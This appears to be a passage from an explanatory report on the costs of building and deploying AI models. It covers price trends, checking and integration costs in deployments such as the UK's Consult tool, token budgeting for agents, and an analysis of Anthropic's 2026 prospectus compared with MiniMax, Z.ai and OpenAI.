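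The cost of running the best available model has meanwhile risen 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, although this seems to rest on only five to seven record-setting models per test. Both trends can hold at once. If computation gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. For a task that costs $1 today, a buyer content with today's quality might pay 10 to 20 cents a year from now, while one who always uses the best model might pay $3 to $18.

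Epoch AI argues that high costs per use do not last. This is true for a fixed task, but customers tend to move on to harder ones. Bain found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew 4.5-fold, so total spending more than doubled.

To benefit from falling prices, a buyer has to switch models, and every switch requires new tests. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a company changing the price of an existing proprietary model. Some old open models even became more expensive, because the cheapest providers stopped offering them.

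### What the buyer still pays for

AI processing can be a small part of the cost of deployment. The British government's Consult tool sorts public comments on planned policies by theme, which staff would otherwise do. In 2025, it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the processing cost £240 and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

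The government also puts the manual sorting of responses at 75,000 working days and £20 million a year, or about £267 per working day. At that rate, assuming seven-and-a-half-hour days, the checking cost about £780, roughly three times the £240 spent on the AI, which brings the total to about £1,020. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official description of the tool, puts the old method at up to £100,000 per consultation and reports that early tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper. Dividing £100,000 by £240 gives about the same ratio, but including the checking lowers it to about 100. The £1,020 also leaves out the cost of the engineers who built the tool and of the detailed manual reviews of responses from stakeholders.

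The savings on a whole project are even smaller. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that a similar tool saves 50–70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. People still have to review the themes, write the report and manage the project, and those costs would remain even if the AI were free.

How much to check is the buyer's most important decision. Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses is 1.6 seconds each, so the experts can only have looked at a sample. When the government tested Consult on a consultation about disability benefits, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response, as Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports. At that pace, checking all 50,000 would take 264 hours and cost £9,400. A general formula is:

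cost per case = processing + share checked × cost of a check + share of errors missed × cost of an error

A 19-second check costs 19 pence. If 5% of the results are wrong and a check always catches the error, checking every result saves money when an error costs more than about £3.80. For Consult, a misfiled comment does little harm, since reviewers' corrections moved the average theme by only half a place in the ranking. A wrong decision about someone's benefits would do more harm.

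The system has to be tested again for each new subject. For the disability consultation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, 17,000 of them twice. At 19 seconds per review, this took about 550 hours, or £20,000 in staff time, which is more than 80 times the £240 cost of processing the water review. The reviewers left 73% of the results unchanged. By comparison, two reviewers agreed exactly on 65% of the responses they both saw.

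Once people have recorded the right answers, a buyer can reuse them when a new model replaces the old one, so the next test costs little more than the processing. But reviewers who start from the old model's answers may accept them too readily. The Department for Transport's tool scored 0.93 out of 1 against answers staff made by correcting its output, and 0.75 against answers they produced without seeing it. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Answers that people produce independently cost more but test a new model more fairly.

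Monitoring can be cheap by comparison. Checking 1,000 responses a month at 19 seconds each takes just over five hours. Integration usually costs more, and its cost per case depends on how long the system stays in use. Suppose two engineers, at $400,000 a year each, spend three months connecting a model to a company's databases and software. That costs $200,000, or 67 cents per case if the system handles 100,000 cases a year for three years, but $2 per case if the company replaces it after one year. The British government stopped developing Redbox, an assistant that 5,330 officials used at its peak, after software companies began including similar assistants in products that officials already had.

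### Costs passed on to users

A deployment can look cheaper than it is because the company's accounts omit costs that customers bear, as with automated call centres. Suppose an automated line saves a company $4 per call but takes each caller ten minutes longer. If callers' time is worth $15 an hour, they lose $2.50 each, leaving a net gain of $1.50. If a third of them then have to call again and spend another 20 minutes, the average loss rises to $4.17, which is more than the company saves.

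A company can find such costs only by measuring the time from a customer's first contact until the problem is solved, and counting the customers who give up. Average call length is misleading, because callers who hang up in frustration shorten it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues add slower effects that are harder to price, such as people simplifying their language so that a machine understands them, or losing skills in tasks they have handed over to an assistant.

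### How deployment estimates go wrong

Most companies seem to underestimate these bills. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* cites a survey in which 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. In another survey, a fifth of respondents said their organisations had restricted AI use because of its running costs.

Token use is hard to predict even for a single task. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every task, and the most expensive run cost on average twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Success rates levelled off in the more expensive runs, where agents often reopened and edited the same files. Experts' estimates of how long a task would take a person predicted token use only roughly: 7% of the tasks estimated at less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts correlated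 only weakly to moderately with actual use, and every model underestimated it.

A trial on real tasks gives a better cost estimate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a cheap trial run can predict what a new programming task will cost, and that clearer instructions substantially reduce token use on some tasks. The budget should use the trial's average cost per task, not the median. If 90 tasks cost $1 each and ten cost $20 each, the median is $1 but the average is $2.90. The budget should also include failed attempts, since the customer pays for them too. If a successful attempt costs $2, a failed one costs $3 and 70% of attempts succeed, the average cost per success is $3.29.

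A trial cannot predict how much people will use a tool once they have it. Uber encouraged its staff to use AI as much as possible and ranked its engineers by usage. It spent its 2026 AI budget in the first few months of the year. By June it had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Rogelberg's *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (2026) reports that Uber later reduced its cost per token through better caching and a different default model, while the number of employees using the most advanced tools quadrupled. Uber did not say whether its total computing use rose or fell. A cap does set an upper limit on spending. For 1,000 engineers with two tools each, Uber's would allow at most $36 million a year.

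## Checking an estimate against developers' accounts

Outsiders can rarely check what a single model cost, but companies that sell shares to the public must publish their total spending. MiniMax and Z.ai did so for their listings in January 2026. Anthropic published a prospectus, which describes a company to possible investors, on 26 October. The prospectus gave figures to the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter.

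An estimate of a company's costs has to fit within these totals, and a smaller developer can check whether its own budget is divided in similar proportions. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes Anthropic's 2026 figures as unaudited, so they could still change.

### What Anthropic spent

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
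| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion (53% of costs) | $9.86 billion (56%) |
| Staff, including share awards | $3.15 billion (19%) | $1.7 billion (10%) |
| Matching employees' donations | Not separate | $2.0 billion (11%) |
| Sales, marketing and everything else | $4.88 billion (29%) | $4.0 billion (23%) |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.69 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion |

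Anthropic's total operating costs rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Compute accounts for about $4.3 billion of the rise. The company had rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Another $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' gifts to charity.

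An estimator should exclude Anthropic's donations, which have nothing to do with building or running models, but count the short-term compute, which is a real cost of that work. Without the donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

As with the first half, comparing the operating and adjusted results separates share awards from salaries. The adjusted profit in the third quarter was 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. That is $3.1 billion higher than the reported operating result, which was a loss. Subtracting the $2.0 billion for donations leaves about $1.1 billion of share awards, so salaries and other staff costs were only about $0.6 billion of the $1.7 billion staff bill.

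The last cost line in the table affects comparisons with other companies. In the first half, it included $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Anthropic sells part of its service through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a sales and marketing cost (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). If it counted only the part it keeps as revenue, both revenue and costs would be lower, and compute would be a larger share of costs. Removing the entire $3.17 billion, which is certainly too much, would raise compute from 53% of costs to 65%.

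### Why the $80.7 billion loss says little about models

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.748 billion, five times its revenue and more than 100 times its operating loss. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) lists a separate expense of $72.388 billion for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Franzen identifies another $8.72 billion in non-cash charges on other financial instruments. These and the operating loss add up to slightly more than the net loss, presumably because interest on Anthropic's savings offset some of the total.

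A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion on a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If investors later value the company at $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion. The company then records a $2 billion expense, although it has not spent that money on training or anything else. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, so its notes became far more valuable within the half-year.

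The loss is therefore largely a result of the company's success with investors, who record a corresponding gain in their accounts. Amazon, for example, reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly on its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Cash is a better measure than net loss of what Anthropic has used up. In the first half, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more than they paid out, partly because of the timing of customer payments and bills. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It could not have that much left if its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 had been money spent.

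### Research or serving customers?

The compute bill covers both model development and inference for customers. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is what it spent serving tokens to customers, at $2.4 billion for the first half. If all of this was compute, serving took 27% of the $8.945 billion bill, and most of the remaining $6.5 billion went to research and development (R&D). This fits Downing's (2026) account in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic used less than a third of its compute to serve customers and most of it for R&D.

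Kahn also reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for R&D in the same six months. This can't be right, because it is more than the company's entire compute bill.

The $9.7 billion is most likely the whole R&D budget, including staff. Companies can sort the same costs by kind, such as compute and staff, or by purpose, such as research and sales, and the two are easy to confuse. Adding the $3.15 billion staff bill to the $6.5 billion of compute not used for serving gives about $9.7 billion. This match doesn't prove that the figure is the R&D budget, because the sum could be too high, since some employees work in sales or administration, or too low, since R&D has costs other than compute and staff.

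The figure to use for R&D compute is $6.5 billion. Using $9.7 billion would overstate R&D compute by almost half. Epoch AI also gives a figure of $9.7 billion for Anthropic, but that is an estimate of all Anthropic's costs in 2025.

The split between research and serving can change quickly. Kahn's figure for serving was 135% higher than a year earlier, so serving must have cost about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of the compute bill. The rest of the bill then grew fivefold in a year. Revenue grew 14-fold, so the cost of serving fell from 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue. An estimator who applied the 2025 split to 2026 would have underestimated R&D compute by about $1.5 billion.

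### Four developers compared

The table shows what share of total costs each company spent on R&D compute, serving, staff and everything else. The totals leave out financing costs and unrealized changes in the value of notes, but include stock awards where the source allows.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 39% | 14% | 19% | 29% |
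| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (rough) | 25% | 25% | At least 18% | At most 33% |

The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from Epoch AI's reading of the companies' listing documents. Z.ai spent little on serving because it sold little. Its revenue of $27 million covered only 9% of its costs, and MiniMax's revenue of $53 million covered 17%, so investors paid for most of the research at both companies. By contrast, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 covered 96% of its operating costs.

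The OpenAI row combines several sources. Cape Fear Advisors, discussing OpenAI's income statement, put the company's costs at $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft. The figure is probably for 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, also about half of $34 billion.

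Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and inference, which puts each at about 25% of costs. Share awards of $1.5 million for each of 4,000 employees come to $6 billion, or 18% of costs. That excludes salaries, so the true staff share is higher. An error of a few billion dollars in any of these figures would change the row noticeably, but compute would still be the largest cost by far.

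Press reports can be a good substitute for unpublished accounts. Before Anthropic's filing, Epoch AI used them to estimate that the company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to R&D and $2.7 billion to inference. According to the filing, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months. The estimate would be right if it spent another $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is plausible after $2.0 billion in the third. The press's revenue figure of $4.5 billion was also close to the actual $4.585 billion.

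### Testing the invented project's budget

The invented project's budget includes $5–18 million for R&D compute, $5–14 million for data and $8 million for a team of 20. Before comparing it with company accounts, the estimator has to classify costs the way those accounts do. The data budget includes filtering web text and generating synthetic text, but nearly all of their cost is computation. Moving them to the compute budget gives $6.8–22 million for compute and $3.2–10.2 million for data from outside suppliers.

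| | R&D compute per dollar of staff cost | R&D compute per employee per year |
|---|---|---|
| Invented project | $0.90–2.80 | $0.3–1.1 million |
| MiniMax | $3.00 | $0.5 million |
| Z.ai | $2.50 | – |
| Anthropic | $2.10 | $2.5 million |

The top of the project's range looks normal for a small developer. The bottom looks low, since every company in the table spends more than twice as much on compute per dollar of staff cost as the project would. Leaving out Anthropic's share awards gives a fairer comparison, because the project's $400,000 per person includes few shares. Anthropic then spends $5 to $8 on R&D compute per dollar of staff cost, which widens the gap. With 20 people and only $6.8 million of compute, the estimator may have included too many people or too few experiments.

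Data from outside suppliers takes 18–25% of the project's budget. Anthropic's costs other than compute, staff and sales came to 10% of its total, and that 10% covered far more than data. The project may still be right to spend a larger share, because an hour of a lawyer's time costs a small developer as much as it costs a large one, while Anthropic's compute bill is hundreds of times the project's. But the difference is a good reason to check whether the project needs as many as 10,000 hours of expert work.

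### How fast compute spending grows

Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The filing supports the estimate for Anthropic. If the company spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be $28.7 billion, 66 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. That is average growth of 4.0 times a year.

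Growth is less steady when measured over shorter periods. Spending in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times as high as a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was 4.8 times as high. Some of the third-quarter increase came from higher prices. At the five-year contract prices that Cape Fear Advisors found, the $5.0 billion of short-term compute would have cost $1.2–2.3 billion, and total spending for the quarter would have been 3.0 to 3.5 times as high as a year earlier.

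The same purchases probably explain most of the fall in revenue per dollar of compute, from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. Anthropic's price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, but without them the ratio would still have fallen to $1.78.

Growth also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI cites forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will each have 5–6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, 2.5 to 3 times as much as a year earlier. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, Epoch AI expects the companies' computing power to grow about fourfold. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they mean growth in dollars, power or chips.

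None of these growth rates can continue for long. Fourfold annual growth would take Anthropic's spending to $115 billion in 2027 and $459 billion in 2028, more than all the payments it has so far committed to make before 2031. But Anthropic has already committed to rapid growth for the next year. Its payments due in the 12 months after September come to $69.8 billion, more than three times what it spent on compute in the previous 12 months.

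### What accounts leave out

Accounts cover a set period, but a model's development may span several periods and overlap with work on other models. Anthropic's $6.5 billion paid for work on models it released in the first half of 2026, others it planned to release later, and probably some it abandoned. Even a complete log of training runs would not give a separate cost for every product, because some products share a model. Sacra notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model with different safeguards.

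The accounts limit how much any one model could have cost. If Anthropic used the same share of its R&D compute for final training runs as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, roughly 10–23%, all its final runs in the half-year cost $0.6–1.5 billion in total. A claim that one of them cost $5 billion would therefore need very good evidence.

Spending on data is harder to find because it can be spread over several lines of the accounts. A developer may record payments to experts as contractor fees, or treat a multi-year licence as an asset and charge part of its price to each year. Anthropic's costs other than compute, staff and sales were $1.7 billion in the first half. That could include spending on training environments at the rate of $1 billion a year, which it had reportedly discussed, but the accounts don't show whether it does.

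The recorded cost of compute may also differ from its market price. A cloud company that invests in a developer may pay partly in credits, which the developer can use only for that company's services. Suppose a developer exchanges shares for credits with a list price of $100 million, but could have rented the same chips elsewhere for $60 million. If its accounts use the list price, they overstate the market cost by two-thirds. Similar doubts apply to any deal in which the supplier also owns shares in the developer, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

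Finally, some chips serve more than one purpose. A developer needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day and can use the spare ones for experiments at night. It then has to decide how much of their cost to count as serving customers and how much as research. For example, a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half might have gone on such chips, all of it counted as research. Moving that amount to serving would raise the cost of serving from $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion, or from 27% of the bill to 37%, with no change in the work the chips did.
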